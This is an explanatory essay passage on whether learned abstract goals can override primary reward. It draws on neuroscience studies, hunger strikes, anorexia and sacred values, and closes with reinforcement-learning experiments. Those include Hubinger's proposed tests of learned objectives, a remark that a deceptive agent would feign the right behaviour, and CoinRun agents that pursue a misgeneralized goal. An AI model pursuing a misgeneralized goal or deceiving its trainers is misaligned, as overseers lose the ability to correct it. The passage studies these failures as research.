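Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had people use a joystick to drive a truck to a package and deliver it to a house. The truck turned to face a random direction after every movement, so each step took some effort. On some trips, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

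Suppose the package starts 4 steps from the truck and 6 from the house, then jumps to a place 7 steps from the truck and 3 from the house. The whole trip is still 10 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery worth 1 has a value of 0.35 both before and after the jump. But the package is now farther from the truck. If reaching it earns a pseudo-reward of 1, the value of that pseudo-reward drops from 0.66 to 0.48. An ordinary reinforcement learner would have no prediction error, while a hierarchical one would have a negative error of about 0.18 at the level of the subgoal.

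The researchers looked for this second error in the brain. They compared jumps that took the package farther from the truck with jumps that left it at the same distance, to rule out surprise at the movement alone as an explanation. In nine people wearing electrodes on their scalps, the jumps farther away produced a dip in voltage like the one that usually follows bad news about a reward. Thirty other people played the game during functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that earlier studies had linked to disappointing outcomes, was greater the farther away the package jumped. For 14 people in a third group, the package jumped closer, and activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that often responds to better-than-expected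 rewards.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that people just enjoyed picking up packages. If so, the package would be an ordinary reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning would predict the same errors. They gave 22 people a choice between two packages. People who enjoyed the pick-up itself should have favoured the nearer package. The length of the whole trip strongly affected their choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect.

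The robot in the room with two doors faced the same kind of choice, and its worker took the nearer door when its only task was to leave. The people in this experiment chose a package by the length of the whole route. Their brains apparently registered progress towards the package separately, but the subgoal of reaching it did not affect their choice.

The signal may also be less like a reward than it first appeared. In a later study of 30 people, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues moved the target closer and saw activity rise in much the same frontal area that had responded when the target moved farther away. So that area seems to respond to the size of the surprise, whether good or bad. The size alone isn't enough to learn from, because a learner also needs to know whether to repeat what it just did.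 The nucleus accumbens might have supplied that information, but it didn't respond to the closer target in this study.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues then scanned 40 people while the target made jumps that changed both the distance to the target and the length of the whole trip. They expected the frontal area to respond to both kinds of error, but it responded only to changes in the whole trip. They found no response to the subgoal even when they relaxed their statistical threshold. The brain may attend to a subgoal mainly when nothing has changed in the larger goal it serves. That would be efficient for making deliveries, but it gives little support to the idea that a subgoal can persist when it conflicts with the overall reward.

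Neither study tested whether the signal trains people. The participants already knew how to deliver a package, so the researchers measured how they reacted to news, not whether their behaviour changed.

### Pictures that count as rewards

The package was at least a step towards payment. A harder test is whether people can learn from an outcome that has never been connected with any reward, because it matches their goal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, cite an experiment by McDougle and colleagues (2022) in which people did this. Abstract goals they had seen only once took on value and contributed to the brain signals involved in learning values.

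Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, studied how people do this and what drawbacks it has. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks of trials, a correct key displayed "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In other blocks, each trial began with two unfamiliar fractal patterns, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal. A correct key then displayed the goal pattern, and a wrong key displayed the nongoal pattern.

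The 54 participants in the first experiment learned from the patterns, but less well than from points. Even in the easiest case, when the same pattern was the goal throughout a block, their accuracy was probably 3 to 10 percentage points lower. It fell further as the number of goal patterns in a block rose from one to four. They were just as good at recognising the goal pattern when it appeared, so the difficulty was in learning from it.

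A second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of goal pictures the same and changed how simply a rule could describe them. The pictures were geometric figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks, a single feature was enough to identify the goals, such as when every solid figure was a goal. In others, people had to consider all three features together. They learned the keys better with the simple rule, by somewhere between 3 and 13 percentage points.

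Molinaro and Collins think that people first hold a new goal in working memory, the small store of information a person can actively keep in mind, which leaves less capacity for learning. With practice, they suggest, people reduce the goal to a simple rule that passes into long-term memory and takes no effort to apply. The experiments don't establish how the brain would do this, and Molinaro and Collins leave that open.

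In the earlier calculation of extinction, a concept's starting value of 10 came from past rewards. Here, telling participants that a meaningless pattern was the goal was enough to make it guide their learning within minutes. A political cause might similarly motivate a person partly because she has adopted it as a goal, before it has brought her anything. If simple rules are easier to keep in mind, "eat nothing" may also be an easier goal to maintain than a diet with a dozen exceptions, although this extrapolates a long way from experiments with coloured shapes.

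Simplifying a goal can also change what it refers to. Someone who has memorized four goal figures, all solid, would not count a fifth solid figure as a goal, but someone who has simplified the four to "anything solid" would. The two would behave identically until the fifth figure appeared, like the agents that learned about red doors.

A sceptic could argue that the patterns never became rewarding. Participants knew that their task was to find the correct keys, so the goal pattern may have served only as a sign that they had found one. The reward would then have been being right, or doing what the experimenter asked. The added difficulty of having several goals doesn't rule this out, because several signs for "correct" would also be harder to remember than one.

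### Points given up for a goal

In another set of experiments, people did lose out by valuing an option that had met their goal. The earlier paper by Molinaro and Collins begins with data that Bavard and colleagues collected from 800 people, who learned about options in pairs. One option gave 10 points a quarter of the time, an average of 2.5, but was the worse of its pair. Another gave 1 point three quarters of the time, an average of 0.75, and was the better of its pair. When these two options later appeared together, people chose the one averaging 2.5 points only 42 per cent of the time.

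The usual explanation is range adaptation, in which the brain rescales each outcome by the best and worst outcomes available in the same setting:

rescaled reward = (reward − worst) / (best − worst)

Molinaro and Collins propose that people also reward themselves for reaching a goal, which in these games is to pick the best option on offer. The reward they learn from is then a mixture,

ω × goal reached + (1 − ω) × points

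where "goal reached" is 1 or 0, and ω (omega) is the weight that a person gives to the goal.

To separate the two explanations, Molinaro and Collins taught 50 people about two sets of three options, each paying about 14, 50 and 86 points. In the first set, the middle option often appeared with only the 14-point option, so choosing it often met the goal. In the second set, it often appeared with only the 86-point option, so choosing it usually missed the goal. Range adaptation gives both middle options the same value, because (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) is 0.5 in either set. But when people had to choose between the two, they took the one from the first set 76 per cent of the time. They also guessed that it paid about 56 points and the other about 39. The result was the same in a second sample of 55 people, and in a control version where the unavailable option stayed visible.

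The older data are less clear. The goal account fitted best for the 800 people, and slightly better than range adaptation for a group of 75 that included people with schizophrenia. In a group of 60, range adaptation fitted slightly better. Some people may learn in the way the goal account describes, and others by range adaptation.

The fitted weights show roughly how strong the goal was. If points run from 0 to 1, reaching the goal adds ω and a difference of d in points counts for (1 − ω)d. The goal therefore outweighs the difference whenever d is less than ω/(1 − ω). When ω is 0.2, this threshold is 0.25. The average ω in the data from 800 people was 0.56, which is enough to outweigh the largest possible difference, 1.

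This is an override in the sense that a learned value outweighed what the reward supported, but it is a modest one. A point in a computer game is worth very little, and the goal itself came from the reward, since it was to collect as many points as possible. People kept using it in a setting where it no longer served that purpose. They might well have corrected the mistake if they had played on with full feedback.

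In most experiments on choice, the option that best meets the goal is also the most rewarding, so researchers can't tell which of the two the brain is tracking. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated them by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option in a set instead of the best. In three behavioural studies and one with functional MRI, an option's match with the current goal explained choices and brain activity better than its reward value did. They also detected a separate signal for expected reward. So the brain still registered the reward while people acted on the goal, much as a hunger striker still feels hungry. However, the task only required people to identify an unattractive option, which is much easier than giving up an attractive one.

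### Dieters and snacks

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) set a goal against a reward that people wanted. They recruited people who were watching their weight but said they enjoyed junk food. In a scanner, each person rated 50 foods for taste and for health. They then chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral, knowing they would have to eat their choice from one of the trials at the end.

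A common way to model this choice is as a weighted sum. On scales from −2 to +2, suppose that a chocolate bar scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, and that the neutral food scores 0 on both. Someone who gives taste a weight of 0.7 and health a weight of 0.3 values the chocolate at

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8

and eats it. Someone with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 values it at −0.4 and declines. Both of them like chocolate equally.

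The original study compared 19 people who mostly resisted such foods with 18 who didn't. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, rose with how much a person wanted each food overall. This activity reflected both health and taste in the people who mostly resisted, but only taste in the others. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and towards the side, was more active when people resisted temptation. Hare and colleagues concluded that it adjusts the value signal in the ventromedial region so that long-term goals count towards it.

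That would have been a good explanation of how an abstract goal wins. More than 2,000 later works cited the study before anybody repeated it directly. *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) did so with 80 people in the Netherlands, following a plan published in advance. Only 6 of the 80 met the original definition of a successful dieter. The researchers had planned for this and used a looser definition, which gave them 15 successful dieters and 65 others. The groups still behaved very differently. The 15 accepted 19 per cent of the foods they liked but considered unhealthy, and the 65 accepted 73 per cent.

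The value signal replicated, with activity in the ventromedial region again following how much people wanted each food. This activity also reflected health ratings in the successful dieters and not in the others, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The original study did not report a test of that difference.

The role of the dorsolateral region did not replicate. If anything, the successful dieters showed less activity there than the others when they resisted a food. Scholz and colleagues reproduced the original pattern only when they used one of the original study's methods, picking out for each person the single spot in the region where the expected effect was strongest. The same method also produced the effect in white matter, the brain's wiring, where it should not appear. When they averaged over the whole dorsolateral region, they found no difference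 between successful and failed attempts at self-control. The evidence that the two regions work together was mixed, and appeared only when they included all 59 people who had shown any self-control.

Other studies do connect the dorsolateral region with dieting. Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*, studied 41 female students and reported more activity there in those with stronger self-control over food. According to *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*, the region can represent a food's value in line with a person's current goal while the ventromedial region continues to follow taste. But the goal's influence seems to fade as soon as the person stops concentrating on it. If that is right, this kind of control would not suit a fast lasting days unless the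 faster could keep her cause constantly in mind.

Given the replication, the evidence for the value signal seems more reliable than the evidence for the controller. The signal suggests that people combine health and taste into a single sum, as the patient agent does with costs and benefits, so it doesn't support Plato's division of the soul.

Dieting experiments also can't distinguish pursuit of an abstract goal from ordinary patience, because the dieter herself benefits from better health later. Some of the original researchers later studied patience directly, and *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* reports that the same two regions are involved when people choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. A better experiment would use a goal whose benefits go to somebody else or arrive after the participant's death. It would also use hungrier people,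 since the Dutch participants had gone without food for only three hours.

### Salt that a rat has never liked

In all these studies, a goal changed how much people valued something. Experiments with salt show that the body can also change something's value, and just as quickly.

In the Dead Sea salt experiment, which Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned that a cue predicted an intensely salty taste, which they disliked. The researchers then depleted the rats of salt. When the rats next encountered the cue, they approached it at once. They had not yet tasted salt while depleted, so they could not have learned from a pleasant experience that it was now worth having.

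Other experiments support the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with a bitter or sour flavour. When they later ran short of salt, they sought out and drank that flavour even without salt in it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that animals are attracted to salt even the first time they run short of it.

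This doesn't fit temporal-difference learning, which would have kept the cue's value negative until the rats had a better experience with it. The rats seem to have stored what the cue predicted and worked out its value from their current needs. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue and the state of the body together determine how strongly an animal wants something. For example, hunger makes food and reminders of food far more attractive.

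This is discouraging for anyone who relies on a learned goal to resist food. A hunger striker can avoid the relief of eating by refusing every meal, but hunger can make the smell of food more attractive without any training. If hunger works as salt deprivation does, even someone who had learned to find prison food disgusting might begin to want it.

However, the experiments show only that one side of the conflict can grow stronger. The rats had no other goal that required them to avoid salt, so the experiments did not test whether such a goal would lose value. The results also may not apply to other needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond differently to the taste of salt depending on whether the animal is short of it. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for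 salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. If salt appetite and thirst depend on partly different mechanisms, hunger could differ from both.

### Reward as distance from a set point

A theory of why salt changes its value comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. The body has set points, such as a certain concentration of salt or level of energy. Let D be a measure of how far the body is from them. The reward for an action is then the amount by which it reduces that distance:

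rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

On this account, a mouthful of salt is rewarding to a rat that has too little salt and punishing to one that has enough. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to how dopamine signals change when animals need salt.

Suppose that D is the square of the distance from the set point, that the set point for energy is 100, and that a meal adds 20. An animal at 40 gets a reward of 60² − 40², or 2,000. At 80, the same meal gives a reward of 20² − 0², or 400. At 95, the meal overshoots the set point, and the reward is 5² − 15², or −200. The theory explains why food is more rewarding to hungry animals without adding a separate rule for hunger.

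Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises such rewards is also doing the best it can to keep its body stable. The main step is short. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its starting distance from the set points, so it can increase the total only by reducing its later distances from them.

A hunger striker seems to do the opposite by deliberately moving away from a set point. Because the distance from that point is squared, her temptation to eat grows quickly. If she loses 10 units of energy a day and a small meal would restore 10, eating is worth 100 after one day and 900 after five. If the value of her cause stayed constant, it would have to be very high from the start, or she would soon eat.

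Juechems and Summerfield (2019) proposed that the brain handles abstract goals with the same computation. A person can have a set point for her savings, her career or the rights of women, and whatever brings her closer to it is rewarding. Molinaro and Collins cite a brain-imaging study by Juechems and colleagues that fits this proposal. While people decided whether to accept an offer, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex reflected how much the offered reward was worth for their current goal.

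If the proposal is right, a hunger strike is a movement through two kinds of distance at once. Call the striker's distance from her energy set point h and her distance from political equality c, and suppose that her total distance is

D = h² + wc²

where w is how much the cause matters to her. Say that each day of fasting adds 1 to h and takes 1 off c. When h is 5 and c is 20, another day costs her 6² − 5², or 11, and gains her w times 20² − 19², or 39w. Fasting is worth it if w is more than about 0.28. Fifteen days later h is 20 and c is 5. The next day would cost 41 and gain only 9w, so w would have to be more than 4.5.

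A striker who weighed these distances one day at a time would be most committed at the beginning and most likely to give up when she had nearly succeeded. For the patient agent, by contrast, the value of continuing rises as the payoff gets closer. The prediction for the striker would change if she planned further ahead or if distance were calculated differently, but researchers could at least measure whether people's resolve rises or falls as they approach a goal.

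In this account, the brain computes reward from distances, one of which comes from the abstract goal and another from hunger. The goal therefore doesn't override reward in general, but it does override primary reward when its distance has more weight. Although one of a hunger striker's set points is an idea, her choice would then be the same kind as a choice between food and water.

Abstract set points are hard to locate. A physiologist can measure how much salt a rat lacks before the rat acts, but no physiological test can measure how far a person feels from political equality. A theorist who infers that distance from the person's behaviour can fit any behaviour, as with the suffragettes' medals. Experiments with arbitrary goals partly avoid this problem, because the experimenter announces the goal before anyone acts. The same method could test a goal against hunger directly. Researchers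 could ask volunteers to go without food for a day, give some of them an arbitrary goal that requires refusing a meal, and offer them larger and larger meals until they accepted. The size of the accepted meal would measure the goal's force. If the experimenters later announced that the goal no longer applied, they could also see how quickly that force disappeared.

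## Observed cases: hunger strikes, anorexia and sacred values

Experimenters can ask volunteers to skip a meal, but not to starve for two months to test whether they keep to a goal. Some people have starved themselves for that long, and others have refused large benefits or accepted death for a cause. The harm and loss in these cases are far greater than in any laboratory experiment. But nobody controlled the conditions, and most of the cases are known because they were extreme.

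### The Irish hunger strike of 1981

On 1 March 1981 Bobby Sands, the leader of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) prisoners in the Maze Prison in Northern Ireland, refused food. He and other prisoners wanted the British government to restore the political status it had withdrawn five years earlier. Melaugh, in *The Hunger Strike of 1981*, lists 23 men who took part, and how each man's fast ended:

| How the fast ended | Men | Days without food |
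|---|---|---|
| The striker died | 10 | 46 to 73 |
| His family asked doctors to save him | 4 | 42 to 70 |
| He stopped because his family was going to intervene | 1 | 55 |
| He came off for medical reasons | 2 | 12 and 32 |
| He stopped when the whole strike ended on 3 October | 6 | 13 to 55 |

The ten who died survived for an average of 62 days. No one on the list is recorded as stopping because he was too hungry to continue, although a man who did might have given another reason.

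According to Melaugh, the last six strikers stopped when it became clear that each of their families would ask for medical treatment. A striker can't refuse treatment once he is unconscious, so relatives could now prevent any further deaths, and the fast had lost most of its force as a threat. Stopping then made sense for someone fasting for a political goal, but it also gave anyone who was wavering a way out without disgrace.

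Patience explains these fasts less well than it explains Wallace Dunlop's, which ended in her release, because a man who dies gets no later reward, at least in this life. The first strikers may have expected the government to give in before they died. But 19 of the 23 joined after Sands's death, several of them to replace men who had died, and the government was still refusing to grant political status. In late July, two political parties that supported the prisoners suggested suspending the strike for three months, but the strikers refused.

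The strikers did have other rewards, though. While Sands was fasting, 30,492 people voted to make him a Member of Parliament, and about 100,000 came to his funeral. Later strikers could expect similar honour, and looking forward to it may have been rewarding while they were alive. The journalist Ed Moloney has argued that each death also put huge moral pressure on the men who followed to continue to the end. If the desire for admiration is as basic as hunger, as Byrnes argues, the strikers may have been weighing one primary reward against another. Some may also have expected a reward after death, although several Catholic bishops criticised the strike.

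Doctors who have treated hunger strikers report that hunger pangs often fade after the first few days of a total fast. If so, the squared-distance calculation in the previous section was wrong to assume that the temptation to eat keeps growing with distance from the body's set point. The strikers would have felt their worst hunger in the first week, and then faced mainly weakness, sickness and the fear of death.

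The hunger strikers also made it hard for themselves to stop. Sands handed over leadership of the prisoners before he began, and is said to have passed over his best friend for the role because the friend wouldn't have let him die. In the terms used for hierarchical agents, he was choosing who could interrupt the plan. His persistence therefore depended partly on the organisation around him, which a measurement of how much he valued the cause would have missed.

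The strike shows that people can act against hunger until it kills them, but it gives little evidence of how many could. In September 1981 the Maze held about 380 IRA prisoners and 28 from the smaller Irish National Liberation Army, so the strikers were roughly 6 per cent of a group that was already unusually committed. The organisers added strikers a few at a time, so other prisoners may have been just as willing, but we can't tell from the record.

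### Anorexia nervosa

Anorexia nervosa is a psychiatric illness in which people severely restrict what they eat, fear gaining weight and become dangerously thin. Unlike hunger strikers, they usually aren't restricting food to advance a public cause or win a demand.

*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of 30,384 patients and found 5.06 times as many deaths as expected among people of the same age and sex (95 per cent confidence interval 3.47 to 7.38). The ratio varied widely between studies. It was 15.9 at a French hospital unit for severely ill patients, but 0.7, meaning fewer deaths than expected, among all the residents of one American city who had sought care for anorexia. The average was 6.11 in samples from clinics and 2.60 in samples from whole populations, but there were only four population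 samples and the difference could be due to chance. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, which used English health records, reports a death rate 3.49 times that of the comparison group.

These figures don't measure how often a goal overrides hunger. About 21 per cent of the deaths were suicides. Heart problems accounted for another 19 per cent, but Lai and colleagues based that estimate on only 14 cardiac deaths out of 77. Someone who dies of heart failure after years of undereating may well have died from restricting food, but she may not have chosen to risk her life for thinness.

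Researchers also disagree about why people with anorexia keep restricting food. One view is that they have unusually strong self-control and use it to pursue thinness, which would make anorexia a case of a goal overriding hunger. Another is that restriction starts as a deliberate diet and turns into a habit. *Habits and Persistent Food Restriction in Patients with Anorexia Nervosa* describes how compliments can reinforce the diet at first, and how the behaviour then continues without them and despite the damage it does. *Avoidance habit learning after recovery from anorexia nervosa* treats the two views as complementary and suggests that sustained self-control is rewarding at first, partly because it reduces anxiety.

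Psychologists call a behaviour a habit if a cue triggers it whether or not the person still wants the outcome. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (Foerde, 2025) reviews tests for this in patients with anorexia. In one task, participants learn to earn points by pressing a left or right button in response to different pictures. The experimenters then tell them that some of the outcomes have become worthless. A person who keeps pressing for the worthless outcomes is acting from habit. Godier and colleagues found no difference between patients and healthy people in two experiments of this type. A later study found stronger habits in patients who only restrict food, and another found no difference in patients who also binge and purge.

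Another task measures how well people use their knowledge of which choices lead where. Foerde and colleagues found that patients planned less than healthy people, even after regaining weight, but did not have stronger habits. Yet patients consistently describe their own behaviour as habitual. The laboratory tasks may fail to detect this because they train new habits with pictures and points in a single session, while a patient may have been avoiding food for years.

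Anorexia might also change how rewarding food is. If food has become repulsive or frightening, refusing it takes less effort than it would for someone who is simply hungry. There is little direct evidence for this. Few studies have measured dopamine in patients, and their results conflict. Some found higher levels or activity than in healthy people, some found lower, and some found no difference.

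Only the self-control account makes anorexia a clear case of an abstract goal outweighing hunger. A habit would resemble an option that keeps running because nothing interrupts it, even when the high level no longer values the outcome. If food has lost its appeal, there is less conflict for the goal to overcome, unless the goal itself caused that loss by acting on the reward signal. All three accounts could be true of one person at different stages of the illness.

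Many patients want to recover and still can't eat normally. For them, the abstract goal is health, and it loses.

### Offers that harden refusal

Researchers cannot vary the reward in hunger strikes or anorexia, but they can come closer to doing so in studies of "sacred values", which people say they would not trade for any material benefit. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person considered a hypothetical peace deal that required their side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as large payments of foreign aid. In others, the opposing side made a symbolic sacrifice, such as renouncing a claim it held sacred.

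Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced opposition. If people simply added up costs and benefits, extra money could only make a deal better. For example, if giving up the land is worth −8 and the aid +3, the aid improves the deal from −8 to −5, which is still unacceptable but less so. People who didn't regard the issue as sacred reacted roughly this way.

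The offer of money hardened refusal, which is hard to explain if a sacred value is only a very large number in an ordinary sum. The sum can still explain this if it includes the shame of selling one's homeland. If the shame of taking the money counts as −6, the deal with aid is worth −11. But that explanation needs a separate measure of the shame. Also, nobody in these experiments turned down real money.

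A 2012 experiment by Gregory Berns and colleagues, including Ginges and Atran, used real money. People chose between pairs of opposing statements, some trivial and others about matters such as religion or killing. They could then earn up to $100 for each choice they were willing to reverse by signing the opposite statement. The values they refused to sell were associated with greater activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules. The researchers concluded that people handle sacred values as rules rather than by weighing costs and benefits. The scans are only suggestive, because those regions do other things too, and refusing $100 is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing food for 60 days.

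Other people's opinions matter even for sacred values. In 2019 Nafees Hamid and colleagues scanned 30 men in Barcelona who supported a militant Islamist group, while the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for different values. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which had appeared to control temptation in the original dieting study, was less active when they rated sacred values than when they rated ordinary ones. An overlapping area responded when the men learned that their peers had given different answers, and it responded more in those who were more open to peer influence. So refusing to trade a value doesn't show that a person holds it independently of others' approval.

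### Rigoli's ultimate values

Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, offers a mathematical account of how a cause could grow out of ordinary rewards and then stop answering to them. He starts with basic values, which are built into everybody and include food and pain but also social esteem. An ultimate value is an abstract rule or goal, such as "conquer land" or "do not lie", that a person follows in every setting. The brain selects it because it tends to bring basic rewards across many settings:

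P(ultimate value | reward) ∝ P(ultimate value) × P(reward | ultimate value)

His example is Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. The numbers are the chances of reward from pursuing each in three settings. The last column applies if Alexander expects to be in each setting equally often.

| | Battlefield | Palace | Town square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
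| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

He adopts conquest because it has the best average reward, and he pursues it even in the palace, where luxury would reward him more. Rigoli thinks that brains work this way because following one good rule is easier than evaluating every situation separately. On his account, once a person has selected an ultimate value, they pursue it as an end in itself, sometimes at enormous sacrifice, such as accepting death to promote free trade.

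In the model, how strongly people pursue a value is also separate from how good it makes them feel. Someone who believes that the purpose of life is to suffer for their sins may pursue suffering vigorously because the alternative seems to be hell or the contempt of others. Their mood will still be poor because the value brings little reward. This fits a hunger striker better than the idea that fasting must be pleasant.

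But the step that matters most here, from means to end, is an assumption of the model. The equation explains why Alexander would choose conquest, but not why he would keep to it once he had good evidence that it was no longer worthwhile, or how often he would recalculate. If a hunger striker recalculated on his fiftieth day, the model might well predict that he would eat. Rigoli acknowledges that he hasn't worked out how people learn the probabilities, and that several values might motivate a person at once instead of one taking control.

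### Lapses and relapse

In an extended version of the model, cues can pull a person away from an ultimate value. Rigoli describes an alcoholic whose ultimate value is his family but who is overwhelmed when he sees or craves a drink. With Alexander's numbers, luxury overtakes conquest once the palace makes up more than about 76 per cent of the life he has in mind, if the other two settings share the rest equally. His preference changes because he gives less weight to the settings in which conquest is rewarding, not because he has learned anything new about conquest.

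Lapses are much more common than fasts to the death. In a 2001 meta-analysis of American weight-loss programmes, James Anderson and colleagues found that five years later people were on average about 3 kilograms below their starting weight and had kept off less than a quarter of what they had lost. Some of this regain happens because a lighter body needs less energy, not because people abandon their diets. Hunger also increases. In 2011 Priya Sumithran and colleagues reported that people who had lost weight on a strict ten-week diet were still hungrier a year later than before they began, and that their appetite hormones had not returned to normal.

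Food cues alone can't explain why dieters relapse and the Irish strikers didn't, because a fellow prisoner recalled that food sat in Sands's cell all day. Sands had a rule without exceptions, a public watching him and a fast that would end within weeks. A dieter has to eat something every day, mostly without an audience, and keep to the diet for years. When an abstract goal opposes hunger, the typical outcome is probably closer to the dieter's. An estimate of how often such goals override hunger would be far too high if it were based on famous hunger strikes.

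### Whether dying for a belief is an inner alignment failure

In an online discussion of inner alignment, one participant thought that people's learned goals often conflict with whatever trained them, but that these conflicts are rarely catastrophic, by which they meant fatal. The exceptions they could think of were people who choose to die for their beliefs and people with anorexia, in whom a drive for thinness seemed to override nearly every other goal. Another participant objected that few people with anorexia starve to death, and that suicides among people with the disorder don't obviously result from wanting to be thin.

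Others disputed that death was the right test. If evolution is the trainer, failure means leaving few descendants, and dying young is only one way to fail. If the trainer is the brain's dopamine system, failure would mean that the prefrontal cortex pursues plans that bring persistently little reward, or that it tampers with the reward signal. One participant expected the brain to correct this second kind of failure gradually by learning to avoid unrewarding plans, but suggested that an ascetic could be an exception if his companions reward him for abstaining and he feels punished whenever he gives in. Religious groups may also keep their members away from temptation, as Byrnes keeps away from cigarettes.

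Of the ten Irish strikers who died, nine were in their twenties and one was 30. Their goal was bad for their survival, and probably for their genetic fitness too, unless their deaths somehow helped their relatives. It is unclear whether it was also bad by the standard of reward, because nobody measured how strongly admiration, loyalty and the fear of shame weighed against hunger.

If a man dies after fasting for 60 days, his persistence during the fast is better evidence that his goal could withstand training than his death is. His reward system had 60 days to change the goal, but his brain could learn nothing from the death itself. When someone dies for a belief in a single moment, the reward system has no chance to change the goal.

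## Experiments on agents trained by reinforcement learning

An experimenter who trains an artificial agent writes its reward, and can change that reward and repeat the experiment with many copies of the agent. Nobody can say exactly what rewarded the Irish hunger strikers, or change it to see how their behaviour would differ. It is still hard to find out what goal, if any, an agent has learned, because its behaviour in training is usually consistent with several goals.

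### Showing an agent a false reward

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", listed some experiments that he thought researchers could already run. In one of them, the agent's observations include the reward from its previous step. After training, the experimenter changes the reward value it observes. The agent might keep pursuing whatever earned reward during training, or it might pursue the altered value.

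Suppose that during training an agent earns 1 for each apple it picks and 0 for each pear, and a display shows it each reward. In the test, the display shows 1 for pears and 0 for apples. An agent that has internalised the old objective keeps picking apples, while one that aims to maximise the displayed reward tries a pear, sees the 1 and switches to pears. Hubinger wanted to compare these agents with some that never saw their reward and others that could see in advance what each action would earn.

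The result would probably depend a good deal on the training. If apples were always rewarded, the agent had little reason to learn to read the display, because seeing an apple gave it the same information. If the experimenter had sometimes rewarded pears instead, the agent would have had to read the display. Switching to pears wouldn't show that an agent was safe, since a deceptive agent would switch too.

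Hubinger also proposed giving an agent an action that earns nothing now but raises its reward in the next episode. A commenter doubted that an agent that learned to use this action would have a misaligned goal. If a training scheme scrambled an agent's network whenever it failed an episode and left it alone when it succeeded, the agents that lasted would eventually be ones that also tried to succeed in future episodes. The scheme would have selected for this concern for later episodes, but an observer could easily mistake it for a goal that had overridden the reward.

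A third proposal was to train an agent in an environment where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, and then test it where those goals call for different behavior. Hubinger expected agents to learn goals that were easy to pursue and simple to describe in terms of the agent's observations. Rohin Shah thought ordinary training would almost certainly produce a wrong goal, and that knowing which one wouldn't help much. They also disagreed about whether such an agent would need to search through plans internally, since Shah thought learned rules of thumb could be enough.

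### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on games including CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

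An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested each agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Fixed routine of moving and jumping right | 55.50 |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13 |
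| Agent that pursued two candidate goals equally | 65.42 |
| Agent after a person chose between the two goals | 71.70 |

The trained agent's 59 per cent is weak evidence of even partial success, because a fixed routine that ignores the screen scored only 3.63 percentage points lower. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the whole difference. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

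The last two rows come from a proprietary method that Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, was promoting. The agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without reward, and produced two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, roughly "get the coin" and "get to the right". A person looked at a picture illustrating each and picked one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward. It would turn back for a coin it had passed, which the ordinary agent didn't do. The company tested the method only in this game.

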